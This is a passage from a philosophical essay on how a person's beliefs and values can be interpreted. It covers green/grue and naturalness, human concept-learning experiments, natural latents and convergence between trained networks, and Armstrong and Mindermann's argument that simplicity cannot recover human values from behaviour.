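Pautz notes that Williams says less about reasons for desires than about reasons for beliefs. The perverse account of Sally gives her a desire for severe pain, and we need to know what is unreasonable about that desire. Pautz suggests that feelings might supply the reasons. Just as seeing a rock gives Sally a reason to believe it is there, being in pain may give her a reason to want the pain to stop. This suggestion is plausible and doesn't depend on whether pain has a short definition. But it can't favour green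 distant emeralds over grue ones, because Karl will never experience either.

Moral concepts show another way for reasons to settle what someone cares about. In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams tries to explain why the concept of moral wrongness seems to have an unusually stable reference. The explanation relies on the rationality theory and on assumptions about morality, and Williams distinguishes it from existing accounts that appeal to reference magnetism. According to Chalmers, Williams's account centers on the fact that people who judge an act to be wrong go on to blame whoever did it. If Karl wants to avoid doing wrong, this link between judgment and blame could help determine what he wants, even if wrongness isn't natural. But an interpreter using this method would need to make some moral assumptions.

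Chalmers doubts that substantive rationality fixes content at all. He finds it very easy to imagine people with no morals, and only a little harder to imagine people who never learn from experience. He finds it much harder to imagine someone who can't follow the simplest deduction, or who systematically acts against their own ends. He takes this as evidence that deduction and means-end reasoning matter far more to our idea of an agent than morals or learning from experience. If so, substantive rationality constrains desires even less than it constrains beliefs.

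Making people out to be as reasonable as possible is also risky. Suppose a kind account and a cruel account fit someone equally well, and cruelty is unreasonable. On Williams's theory, the kind account is then true, other things being equal, so the person can't be secretly cruel. Williams can still allow for cruel people whose behaviour and evidence rule out the kind account. Lewis's own theory requires only that people be close enough to rational, and Elliott calls it a myth that the theory maximises rationality.

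Lewis also wanted the physical facts to determine what Karl believes and wants. Williams allows that the facts about justification may themselves depend on physical facts, but doesn't show how to define them in physical terms. Chalmers calls that a huge task, if it is possible at all. So Williams can explain why natural contents often win, but only by relying on facts about justification, which Lewis hoped to do without.

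### Which concepts need magnets

In his essay on reference magnets, Chalmers argues that most concepts don't need naturalness as an outside constraint on what they refer to, because it shouldn't override what informed speakers would say on reflection. If it never conflicts with their judgments, it may be needed only to fix the meaning of the word "natural", which speakers could then use in their own descriptions of gold and everything else. Chalmers finds this picture pleasing but odd, and looks for other ways to fix a small stock of basic concepts. He suggests that conscious experience could fix concepts of colours and sensations, and that patterns of inference could fix those of logic and mathematics.

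Naturalness might help with quaddition, but even there he offers an alternative. Someone who says that 65 plus 78 is 5 could count as adding badly rather than quadding well because of what they ought to answer.

We might not need naturalness to explain why Karl's thoughts about distant emeralds concern green rather than grue if his concept of green gets its content from what he sees, as Chalmers suggested for the concept of a metre. But Williams doubts that the functions of perception can fix such concepts precisely enough. Nearby things are green exactly when they are grue, so a perceptual state with the function of responding to nearby green things may equally have the function of responding to nearby grue things. The same problem arises if "nearby" covers everything that Karl and all his ancestors ever came across. We would then need either a richer theory of perception, perhaps one on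 which conscious experience itself distinguishes green from grue, or an appeal to substantive rationality. But substantive rationality makes Karl's beliefs about the emeralds reasonable on both accounts and gives no obvious reason to prefer either of the desires they attribute to him.

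## Looking for a usable standard in people and trained networks

Nobody can look up the perfectly natural properties, because physics is unfinished, and even a finished physics wouldn't define concepts like friendship. Anyone who wants to score Karl's desires by their naturalness therefore needs a substitute they can measure. The categories people find easiest to learn could serve, as could the categories that very different learners end up sharing. Neither depends on one interpreter's vocabulary. Human learning is also a sensible place to start because Weatherson suggests that naturalness may depend on how human beings generalise.

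### Short rules are easier to learn

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) asked people to learn made-up species of amoeba. The cartoon amoebas differed in three or four two-valued features, drawn from the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. A screen showed every possible amoeba for 10 to 20 seconds, with members of the species in the top half and the rest in the bottom half. Participants then saw the amoebas one at a time in random order and said whether each was a member.

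Feldman scored each species by its Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest formula that picks out the same amoebas. Formulas could use "and", "or" and "not", but only mentions of features counted towards the length. "Shaded" scores 1. "Large and shaded, or small and unshaded" scores 4, because no shorter formula is equivalent. "Grue" has the same form as this longer formula, so on Feldman's count it scores 4 and "green" scores 1.

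In 1961, the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied the six types of rule that use three features to split eight objects into four members and four non-members. The shortest formulas for the six types have lengths 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. People find the types with longer formulas harder to learn, and the three of length 6 about equally hard. Feldman tested 41 types, including those six, and accuracy fell as length rose. People also did better when the members were the smaller group. This may explain an old finding that people learn "and" rules more easily than "or" rules of the same length, since fewer objects are large and shaded than are large or shaded.

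Length and group size together accounted for about half of the variance in performance (R² = 0.50). That is a lot for two such simple factors, but Feldman accepted that other influences must explain the rest. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, described Boolean complexity as a measure of how natural a concept is, and asked how far the result would generalise. It seems to generalise at least a little, since Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that description length also predicted how well people learned categories that vary along two dimensions, including very irregular ones. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, found that large language models' performance on similar tasks also correlated strongly with Boolean complexity.

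These methods can help us decide which logical words to count as basic, a question that definitions left open and on which the length of "grue" depends. *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016) used a large set of concept-learning experiments to compare groups of basic logical operations by how well they predicted people's inferences. A rich group predicted them better than a minimal one, so the choice of logical words needn't be a convention, at least for human beings.

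Experiments can also test which features are basic. Suppose we call an amoeba "matched" if it is large and shaded or small and unshaded. As with "green" and "grue", we can't decide by counting symbols whether to start with "shaded" or "matched", but people find "shaded" easier to learn, which suggests that it is the basic one for them. But this test won't work for the version of "grue" that differs from "green" only for emeralds that nobody could observe, because experimenters can't show people those emeralds.

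People can also care about concepts that are hard to learn. Football fans, for example, care a great deal about the offside rule, which is fairly long. So the experiments support a presumption that Karl's categories are simple combinations of features he can notice, but good evidence about him could easily override it.

### Values about things people infer

The amoebas' features were all visible, but most of what people care about has to be inferred. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values are functions of latent variables, which are quantities in a person's model of the world that the person never observes directly. Karl's eyes register light, but he cares about trees and people. He wants strangers to be happy, not just to look happy to him. His actions will never affect some of those strangers, so his choices can't show how much he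 values their happiness, even if he is perfectly rational.

We can write this as a restriction on U:

U(w) = V(L₁(w), L₂(w), …)

Here each L gives the value in world w of one latent variable from Karl's model, such as a certain stranger's happiness, and V combines those values into a single number. The restriction would help rule out the rival account on which Karl visits Ann only because he wants the universe to contain an exotic particle. Karl has probably never heard of the particle, and if his model has no variable for it, he can't value it. But the interpreter now has to find the variables inside Karl's model, and Lewis's definition of belief doesn't provide them.

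The variables may also correspond to nothing real, since someone might value the happiness of ghosts. Wentworth worries about an AI that tries to help such a person. If it adopts the person's model of the world, it inherits the model's errors, but if it keeps its own model, what the person values may not appear in it. Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the difficulty. For example, an AI that shows people photographs of possible worlds may conclude that they object only to massacres that are covered in the news.

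The pointers problem is Wentworth's name for the task of matching latent variables to things in the world. Trees are a more hopeful case than ghosts, because even an alien with a very different model could notice that you can learn a lot about other trees by examining one.

### When two learners must share a variable

The hope that many different learners will arrive at roughly the same concepts goes by the name of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result that supports part of it. Take two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

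Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation means once you know Λ, learning X₁ gives you no further information about X₂. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, so redundancy means you could work out Λ from either part alone.

An earlier essay, *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024), gives a simple example. Alice draws random green and purple lines. She copies the picture, erases the purple lines from the copy and sends it to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent over the two finished pictures. They satisfy redundancy because anyone can read them off either picture, and they satisfy mediation because, given the green lines, Alice's purple lines give no information about Bob's. Alice's purple lines fail redundancy, because nobody could recover them from Bob's picture. Half of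 the green lines would fail mediation, because the pictures would still share the other half.

Suppose that Carol and Dave make the same predictions about the pictures, and that each uses a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Such a variable must contain everything the two pictures have in common, which includes the green lines. So if Carol's variable is the green lines, she can be sure that Dave's variable determines them, even if she doesn't know what his variable is. Dave's variable might contain much more than the green lines, such as the whole of Alice's picture.

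Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Dave could use either Alice's or Bob's whole picture as his variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. The guarantee requires Dave's variable to determine Carol's whichever he chooses, so hers must be recoverable from each picture alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Real examples of natural latents are only approximate. The temperature of a gas is nearly a natural latent, because measuring any one region gives almost the same answer, and once the temperature is known, the details of well-separated regions are almost independent. The theorems allow for small errors. Suppose you flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, note which side came up more often, and then flip it another 1,000 times. On average, knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often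 in the first. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that same result, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss.

Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive reasons to expect learners to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, which suits a learner with limited memory. It is also the largest that satisfies redundancy, which suits a learner who can't rely on any single observation. But many pairs of observables have no interesting natural latent, and the guarantee requires both learners to make the same predictions and divide up the world in the same way. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes the work for having too few detailed examples and linking them only loosely to the mathematics. This criticism seems fair for values, because concepts like friendship and money are very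 different from temperature. Coins, bank balances and cigarettes in a prison, for example, have little in common except that people accept them as payment.

Even a complete list of natural latents would not rule out every rival account of Karl. The sensible account and the bubble account agree about everything he can observe. The theorem may apply to those things, but it doesn't cover the distant regions where the accounts differ. It also doesn't restrict V. If Karl values grue emeralds, the inputs to that value are colours, places and numbers, which might all be natural latents even though V combines them in an odd way.

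### Whether trained networks agree

Neural networks are the easiest learners to compare, because researchers can read their internal states. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and usually gives similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks with different training are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones had more similar representations. They also compared vision models with language models, a harder test because the two had learned from different kinds of data.

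Huh and colleagues' main measure of agreement between vision and language models counts shared neighbours. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten images nearest to the image in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to the caption in the language model. The score is the average fraction of these neighbours that match. Better language models scored higher, but the score reached only 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. The researchers left open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

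One of their smaller results is directly relevant to green and grue. They built one map of colours from how often colours occur together in images and another from language models. Both maps resembled the similarities people perceive between colours.

Many researchers now accept that some convergence is real. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming, though it finds no consensus on what networks are converging to. Critics have mostly questioned how much the measures can show. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that larger networks can score higher by chance. Longer lists of numbers raise some similarity scores even for unrelated data, and networks with more layers give researchers more chances to find a pair that match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled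 the captions and recalculated the scores, then counted only similarity above what shuffling produced.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all the inputs at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them.

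Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that vision and language models agree closely even on neighbours. With only 1,024 images to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing better is available. When the researchers increased the number to 15 million, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a photograph of a car, a vision model might now find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the drop isn't simply a fault in the measure. Longer captions raised agreement between vision and language only up to about 100 to 250 words. Agreement held steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images. The researchers conclude that the two kinds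 of model share broad categories but arrange things differently within them.

Others argue that the agreement goes beyond small neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connected all the inputs in each network with the shortest possible set of links. The networks shared many of these links, and more capable ones generally shared more, but agreement weakened when the links also had to have similar lengths. However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the earlier one. They also found that the correction for chance can itself remove the trend in CKA, because the correction applies to the best score over all pairs of layers. The trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers. They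 think it remains open whether representations converge as a whole.

High similarity may also have little to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that the similarity between language models, measured by CKA, was 0.864 before training and 0.612 afterwards. The similarity that remained was mostly in how the models process their input. Models could also represent a problem similarly while reasoning about it differently.

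The evidence so far supports agreement on broad categories, such as cars and dogs. This helps rule out wild interpretations, but values often depend on finer distinctions. For example, an interpreter may need to know whether someone's idea of friendship includes trading partners, and networks seem to differ most on that sort of detail.

### What convergence would settle

If later studies found that every capable learner ends up with the same categories, down to the fine detail, we could treat those categories as the default candidates for what Karl thinks about and wants. We could then ask for special evidence before crediting him with any others. This standard would be more neutral than English and far more practical than physics. However, agreement among learners would be stronger evidence if they had little in common. Today's networks learn from photographs people chose to take and text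 they chose to write, so the networks may have picked up some of our categories from us.

Agreement between networks also doesn't establish what their states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the platonic hypothesis has no adequate account of what fixes content, and connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose one state in a network responds to cows, and also to horses at dusk. It might represent cows and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent anything that is either a cow or a horse at dusk. Finding the same state in a second network would leave both options open. Similarly, "green" and "grue" sort every photograph ever taken in the same way, so perfect agreement between two networks on those photographs wouldn't settle which category they share.

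Even if we knew exactly what every category meant, we could still disagree about what someone desires. Suppose two observers see Karl take a third slice of cake while he is on a diet. They have the same ideas of cake, pleasure, health and weakness of will, and they agree about what he will do tomorrow. One could still think he values the cake more than his diet while the other thinks he is making a mistake.

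## Scoring an account by its length: why the simplest ones can be degenerate

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the shortest account of a person doesn't work for values, although scientists often use a similar method when two theories make the same predictions. The shortest accounts of a person include one on which she never makes a mistake, one on which she makes nothing but mistakes, and one on which she doesn't want anything. If they are right, two observers who disagree about whether Karl's third slice of cake was a mistake can't settle it by writing out both accounts of him and choosing the shorter one.

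A simple example is a shopper, Ann, who buys an item if it is on sale or she is tired, and otherwise leaves it on the shelf. That is her whole policy π. Most people would say that Ann likes bargains, dislikes paying full price, and buys on impulse when she is tired. In this account, the reward function R gives 1 to buying on sale, −1 to buying at full price and 0 to leaving the item. The planner p buys if Ann is tired, and otherwise picks the action with the higher reward. On this intended account, Ann's only kind of mistake is paying full price when she is tired.

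### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann start from a theorem whose proof they describe as trivial. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner that turns R into π. The proof is to take the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Suppose Ann buys things when they are on sale or when she is tired. Her only wish could still be to leave every shop empty-handed, if her planner makes her buy in those situations whatever she wants. So even complete knowledge of what Ann would do doesn't rule out any reward function. It also rules out few planners, since any planner that could produce her policy from some reward function remains possible.

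Knowing the program behind the behaviour may not help us choose between accounts of what an agent wants. In *humans have no values*, Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, when it returns to the first. Perhaps the machine wants to press the first button, and the switch works like brain surgery that forces it to press the second. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and the switch frees it from a social obligation. Or perhaps the switch changes which button it enjoys, and it always does what it wants. We know the machine's entire program, and all three descriptions fit it.

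Programs can still infer values quite well if their designers allow only a few planners. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an earlier version of their paper, discuss an experiment by Evans and colleagues in which simulated people walked around a grid of vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops, and a program tried to work out what they liked. The program considered three kinds of people: those who choose well apart from random noise, those who give in to temptation without expecting to, and those who see the temptation coming and plan around it. Each kind either knew or didn't know which restaurants were open, which made six planners. The program did reasonably well, but none of the six planners steered people towards the meal they liked least. If the list had included the reverse of each planner, the program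 couldn't have told people who love doughnuts from people who hate them.

To see how badly this could turn out, suppose an assistant does Ann's shopping for a month. The assistant's regret is the best total reward Ann could have had minus the total she gets. Under R, say, the best possible month is worth 10, the worst is worth −10, and the assistant's month is worth 4, so the regret is 6. But if Ann's real reward function is −R, the assistant's month is worth −4 and the best possible month is still worth 10, so the regret is 14.

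The two regrets add up to 20 whatever the assistant does, so at least one of them must be 10 or more. If R makes the difference between the best and worst months as large as possible, that difference is the most regret anyone could cause, even on purpose, and the assistant risks at least half of it under every policy. Ann's behaviour is compatible with both R and −R, so watching her doesn't reduce the risk.

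This bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017), which studies robots that can't trust their reward readings. If a robot's readings go up whenever it stands in the shower, it can't tell whether showers are good or the readings are wrong. It has the same problem if it bakes cakes instead. A conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought that applying this result to human planners took little work, and that the new and important part of the paper was about simplicity.

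Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems because they show that no method does well without assumptions. A preference for simple hypotheses is usually enough of an assumption, so one might hope that it would also pick out the intended account of Ann.

### Three accounts that copy the policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's rival accounts use two special planners and one special reward function. The indifferent planner p_π outputs π whatever the reward. The greedy planner p_g looks at each situation s and picks the action a with the highest immediate reward:

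p_g(R)(s) = the a that maximises R(s, a)

The reward function R_π assigns 1 to the action π takes and 0 to any other action. The reverse of a planner p, written −p, treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). The reverse of the greedy planner therefore picks the action with the lowest reward.

Each of the following pairs yields π:

- **(p_π, 0):** The indifferent planner outputs π from any reward function, including the one that gives 0 to everything.
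- **(p_g, R_π):** In each situation, only the action that π recommends earns 1, so the greedy planner picks it.
- **(−p_g, −R_π):** By the definition of a reversed planner, −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π), which is π.

On the first account, Ann wants nothing and just responds to each situation in a fixed way. On the second, she wants to do exactly what she does, so paying full price when tired is as wise as anything else. On the third, she hates everything she does, and does it because she always picks the worst option. All three accounts are degenerate, so they can't help anyone tell when she is making a mistake.

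We can also reverse the intended account to get (−p, −R), on which Ann likes paying full price and dislikes bargains. When rested she picks the action she likes less, and when tired she buys. This pair also yields π, because −p(−R) = p(R). It isn't degenerate in the same sense, since it has as much structure as the intended account, but it gets her values backwards.

### Counting the words

To compare lengths, we can use a toy code in which each word or sign counts as one symbol, and commas and brackets don't count. True statements have the value 1 and false ones 0. The planner's output is 1 if Ann buys the item and 0 if she leaves it. "Buy" has the value 1 if the action we are scoring is buying. "Best" and "worst" stand for the actions with the highest and lowest reward. "If x, y, z" means y when x is true, and z otherwise.

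Ann's policy is "sale or tired", which takes three symbols. The five accounts look like this:

| Account | Planner | Reward function | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended (p, R) | tired or best | if sale, buy, −buy | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Reversed (−p, −R) | tired or worst | if sale, −buy, buy | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Indifferent (p_π, 0) | sale or tired | 0 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Greedy (p_g, R_π) | best | buy = (sale or tired) | 1 + 5 = 6 |
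| Anti-greedy (−p_g, −R_π) | worst | −(buy = (sale or tired)) | 1 + 6 = 7 |

All three degenerate accounts are shorter than the intended one, and no account of Ann in this code can be shorter than the indifferent one. The intended account and its reverse are the same length.

These numbers are only illustrative, and a small change can alter the order. Suppose Ann gets 1 for buying on sale or for leaving the item at full price, and 0 otherwise. This reward function is just as sensible and leads to the same choices, but we can write it as "buy = sale". The total is then 6, the same as for the greedy account. For a real person, we need an argument that doesn't depend on such details.

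### Why copying is always cheap

If a planner and reward function fit Ann, applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy, π. So no pair that fits her can have a description many bits shorter than π's. A few short steps also turn π into each of the degenerate pairs, so their descriptions can't be much longer than π's. The degenerate pairs are therefore all close to the minimum description length for a pair that fits her.

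How close depends on how long the steps are. Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations:

- apply a planner to a reward function to get a policy
- turn a policy π into the indifferent planner p_π
- turn a policy π into the reward function R_π
- pair a planner with the reward function 0
- pair a reward function with the greedy planner
- reverse the signs of a pair, turning (p, R) into (−p, −R)

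We can chain these together to get from any pair that fits Ann to a degenerate one. For example, we apply the planner to the reward function to get π, turn π into p_π, and pair p_π with 0. Similar chains lead to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. A language is c-reasonable if each of the three chains, and the sign reversal alone, adds at most c bits to the description length of any starting pair.

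The proof takes only a line or two. Let (p*, R*) be the shortest pair that fits Ann. The first chain turns it into (p_π, 0), so in a c-reasonable language

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p*, R*) + c.

The other two chains give the same bound for the other two degenerate pairs, so all three pairs are within c bits of the shortest possible account.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that c is small for ordinary programming languages. For example, finding the best action takes only a loop that compares rewards, and negating a value takes only a minus sign. They leave it to intuition how small c has to be for a language to count as reasonable.

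*All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) describes a way to build languages with a very small c. We take any general-purpose language and put a 1 in front of all its programs. If a program starts with 0 instead, the computer runs the rest of it and then applies an operation of our choice to the output. That operation adds at most one bit to a description's length, and no description gets more than one bit longer than it was in the original language. To include the three chains and the sign reversal, we can use three-bit labels instead, which makes c at most 3.

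This result doesn't yet show that the degenerate accounts are shorter than the intended one. Suppose the shortest account of a real person takes 1,000,000 bits and c is 500. The degenerate accounts then take at most 1,000,500 bits, but the intended account might take 1,000,200 bits or twice that.

The proof is also specific to Kolmogorov complexity. In a note introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a later version of the essay about the buttons, the AI researcher Rohin Shah says the proof doesn't clearly extend to the other ways machine learning systems favour simple answers. He still takes it as a sign that those would fail too.

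### Why length can't tell bargains from full price

The reversed account needs a separate, even shorter proof. Reversing the signs of (p, R) adds at most c bits, so K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c. Reversing them again restores the original pair, so K(p, R) ≤ K(−p, −R) + c. The two lengths therefore differ by at most c bits.

Unlike the result about degenerate pairs, this one applies directly to the intended account. However complicated the right account of Ann is, there is another of nearly the same length on which she wants the opposite, and relying on it would be the worst possible error for someone shopping on her behalf.

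One could object that even a small difference in length matters. People who use simplicity as a guide to probability usually halve a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit, so a hypothesis that is 10 bits shorter than another starts out about 1,000 times as probable. If the reversed account needs 10 more bits for its minus signs, that might seem enough to reject it.

But changing the language can easily shift lengths by more than 10 bits. The mathematician Leonid Levin, whom Bauwens and colleagues quote, noticed the general problem in the 1970s. Because complexity often appears as an exponent, he thought that for some purposes the difference between languages would have to be only tens of bits to be acceptable in practice. Ideally it would be only a few bits, he wrote, but that would require a very explicit idea of "naturalness". Someone who hoped to use simplicity instead of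 naturalness would then still need naturalness to choose the language.

### Whether the intended account is longer

Armstrong and Mindermann think that the intended account of a real person is much longer than the degenerate ones. Their reason is that it contains information about mistakes, which the policy alone doesn't. We can see this in Ann's case by calculating, for each situation, how much reward she loses by not taking the best action available:

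| Situation | What Ann does | Intended | Reversed | Indifferent | Greedy | Anti-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On sale, rested | Buys | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| On sale, tired | Buys | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Full price, rested | Leaves | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Full price, tired | Buys | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The degenerate accounts have the same loss in every row, so the losses take almost no space to describe. The intended account marks one row as a mistake. A real person faces an enormous number of situations and makes mistakes of many sizes, so a full list of losses could be very long.

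The 2018 version of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper turns this into a theorem with a condition. Let B be the list of losses on the intended account, and let C be an upper limit on the number of bits needed for each of several basic steps. If describing π and B together takes over 5C bits more than describing π alone, then the intended pair is longer than all three degenerate pairs. The proof is that a short program can compute both π and B from the intended pair (p, R), so that pair must take at least K(π, B) − C bits, which is more than K(π) + 4C. None of the degenerate pairs takes more than K(π) + 4C bits.

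The conference reviewer called the condition a strong assumption that the paper didn't justify. The reviewer also complained that the number 5 seemed chosen to make the proof work, and that the result might not mean much without an upper limit on C. After the authors replied, the reviewer found their explanation of the condition convincing and raised the paper's score. But the claim that the intended pair is longer remains a conjecture, and nobody can prove it without first saying exactly what the intended pair for a human is.

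A standard formula helps to show what the conjecture comes down to. The complexity of two things together is roughly the complexity of the first plus whatever it takes to get the second once you have the first. Since (p, R) already determines π, this gives

K(p, R) ≈ K(π) + K(p, R given π).

The last term is the number of bits someone would still need to pick out the intended account if they already knew everything Ann would do. If it is large, the degenerate accounts are shorter than the intended one, and if it is small, they are all about the same length. Length does not favour the intended account by much in either case.

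Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons for thinking that the term is large. The first is that human irrationality is very detailed. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number affects how much people think something is worth. Suppose Ann offers more for a bottle of wine after writing down a high number that she knows is random. Most of us would call this a bias, but if the number were the wine's usual price, we might think her offer sensible. So a rule for spotting anchoring has to specify which numbers are relevant to which decisions, and anchoring is only one of hundreds of biases that psychologists have described.

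On its own, this is not a strong reason. The degenerate accounts also have to describe Ann's whole policy, which includes how she responds to every number anyone might show her. The intended account is longer only because it also labels some of those responses as mistakes.

The second reason, that people vary in what they judge to be rational, bears more directly on the extra term. As with Karl's cake, two friends who know exactly what Ann will do can disagree about whether the things she buys when tired are lapses. At least one of them must be relying on something besides her policy, and probably both are.

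Suppose that, even knowing Ann's whole policy π, we have to make 1,000 separate yes-or-no judgements about which of her habits are mistakes. Each combination of answers gives a different account, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ accounts. Fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs are shorter than 990 bits, so at most about one account in a thousand can have a program that short, even if the program can use π. The intended account could be one of these exceptions if all the judgements follow from some simple principle.

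The third reason is that people have looked for such a principle and failed to find one. This is some evidence that none exists, though not very strong, since a short program can be extremely hard to find.

In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong conjectures that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does. A commenter finds this surprising, because we usually think of a description in terms of beliefs and desires as a simplification. "Ann likes bargains", for example, leaves out almost everything about how she walks, talks and holds a basket. But a decomposition has to yield her policy exactly, so the planner must contain everything that the simple description leaves out. The intended account must also specify which parts are mistakes. The commenter's point would be stronger if we allowed accounts that only roughly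 match her behaviour, as some replies to the argument do.

The conjecture would be false if a short program could derive Ann's mistakes from her policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. The most promising way to do this is to use what she would say about them. Her policy includes her answer to the question "Do you regret buying that?", and a program that looks up the answer might be short. But the program would have to make the normative assumption that her answer is evidence about her values, rather than just another sound she makes. If that assumption were also short, the intended account wouldn't be much longer than the degenerate ones. Length would still give us no reason to prefer that assumption to its opposite.

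### Choosing the language to get the right answer

The claims about length so far all depend on the choice of language, and some languages favour the intended account. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one in which the program "0" outputs the intended account and every other account takes an extremely long program, so choosing the shortest account gives the right answer. But we could also build a language in which "0" outputs the account on which Ann hates bargains. We would need to know what Ann wants before we could choose between the two languages.

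Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how easy these languages are to make. Suppose we have a record of a million coin tosses, which in an ordinary language almost certainly needs a program about a million bits long. We can define a new language in which "0" outputs the record, and "1" followed by any program of the old language does what that program did. The record now takes one bit, and everything else takes at most one bit more than before. The new language is as powerful as the old one, and the standard theory gives no reason to reject it.

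Giving the intended pair a short name helps less if the name can also be used to shorten the indifferent pair. Suppose we add the word "ann" to the toy code as a name for the intended pair, which reduces its length from 8 symbols to 1. If we can't use the new word inside other descriptions, the indifferent pair still takes 4 symbols. But programmers can normally reuse what they have named. Suppose the code also has a word "run", which applies a pair's planner to its reward function. Ann's policy is then "run ann", and the indifferent pair, with "run ann" as its planner and 0 as its reward function, takes 3 symbols.

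In the toy code this saves only one symbol, but for a real person it could save a million bits. The intended pair is now the shortest, but the degenerate pairs have shrunk too and are still only a few symbols longer. We should expect this, because the proof applies to every c-reasonable language, including those designed to favour the intended pair. A language like Müller's avoids this because a program that starts with "1" can't use the shortcut. Such a language isn't c-reasonable for any small c, since getting from the intended pair to the indifferent one adds roughly the whole length of π.

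Many people have wondered whether we could all agree on one language. Andrey Kolmogorov, after whom the measure is named, doubted that anyone could choose one non-arbitrarily, but he guessed that reasonable languages would give lengths differing by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Bauwens and colleagues seem less optimistic. In the days of small home computers, a program that let one language run code written in another might fit into a few kilobytes, which suggests differences of 10,000 to 100,000 bits. They also describe a very compact language by John Tromp, in which one basic theorem about the complexity of pairs still needs an allowance of 1,876 bits.

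Suppose labelling Ann's mistakes takes many thousands of bits. If c is in the hundreds, the intended account could then be longer than the degenerate ones in every language that anyone would seriously propose. If c is closer to 100,000, labelling the mistakes would have to take far more than 100,000 bits before we could be confident that the intended account is longer.

Müller tried to find a principled way to rank languages, based on the idea that unnatural ones should be hard to imitate. His million-toss language needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary one needs a million bits to imitate it. He imagined a computer that reads random bits and keeps turning into whichever other computer those bits specify. If it spent a stable share of its time as each computer, we could treat the computers with the largest shares as the most natural.

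These stable shares don't exist when we include every computer. Müller constructs an endless series of computers, each of which is very likely to turn into a slightly altered version of itself, so the process can move along the series and never return. The method works for some restricted sets of computers, but then we have to choose the set.

He also gives a more general reason for pessimism. We can take any ranking of languages, swap the names of the things that the programs describe, and get another ranking that is just as good. This is very close to Goodman's puzzle about "green" and "grue", and Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on language will run into it. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), considers the more practical rule that the language should be easy to translate into some standard reference language, but points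 out that we would then have to choose the reference language. The 2026 chapter *Solomonoff induction* similarly concludes that the starting probabilities we use for prediction express assumptions we can't ultimately justify, so no set of them is universal.

The choice of language often does little harm in prediction. If we use simplicity to predict a sequence that follows a computable rule, changing the language changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant, so the choice hardly matters after enough data. This guarantee seems to disappear once a system has to act. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly. AIXI is a theoretical agent that weights hypotheses about its surroundings by their simplicity and then takes the action that looks best.

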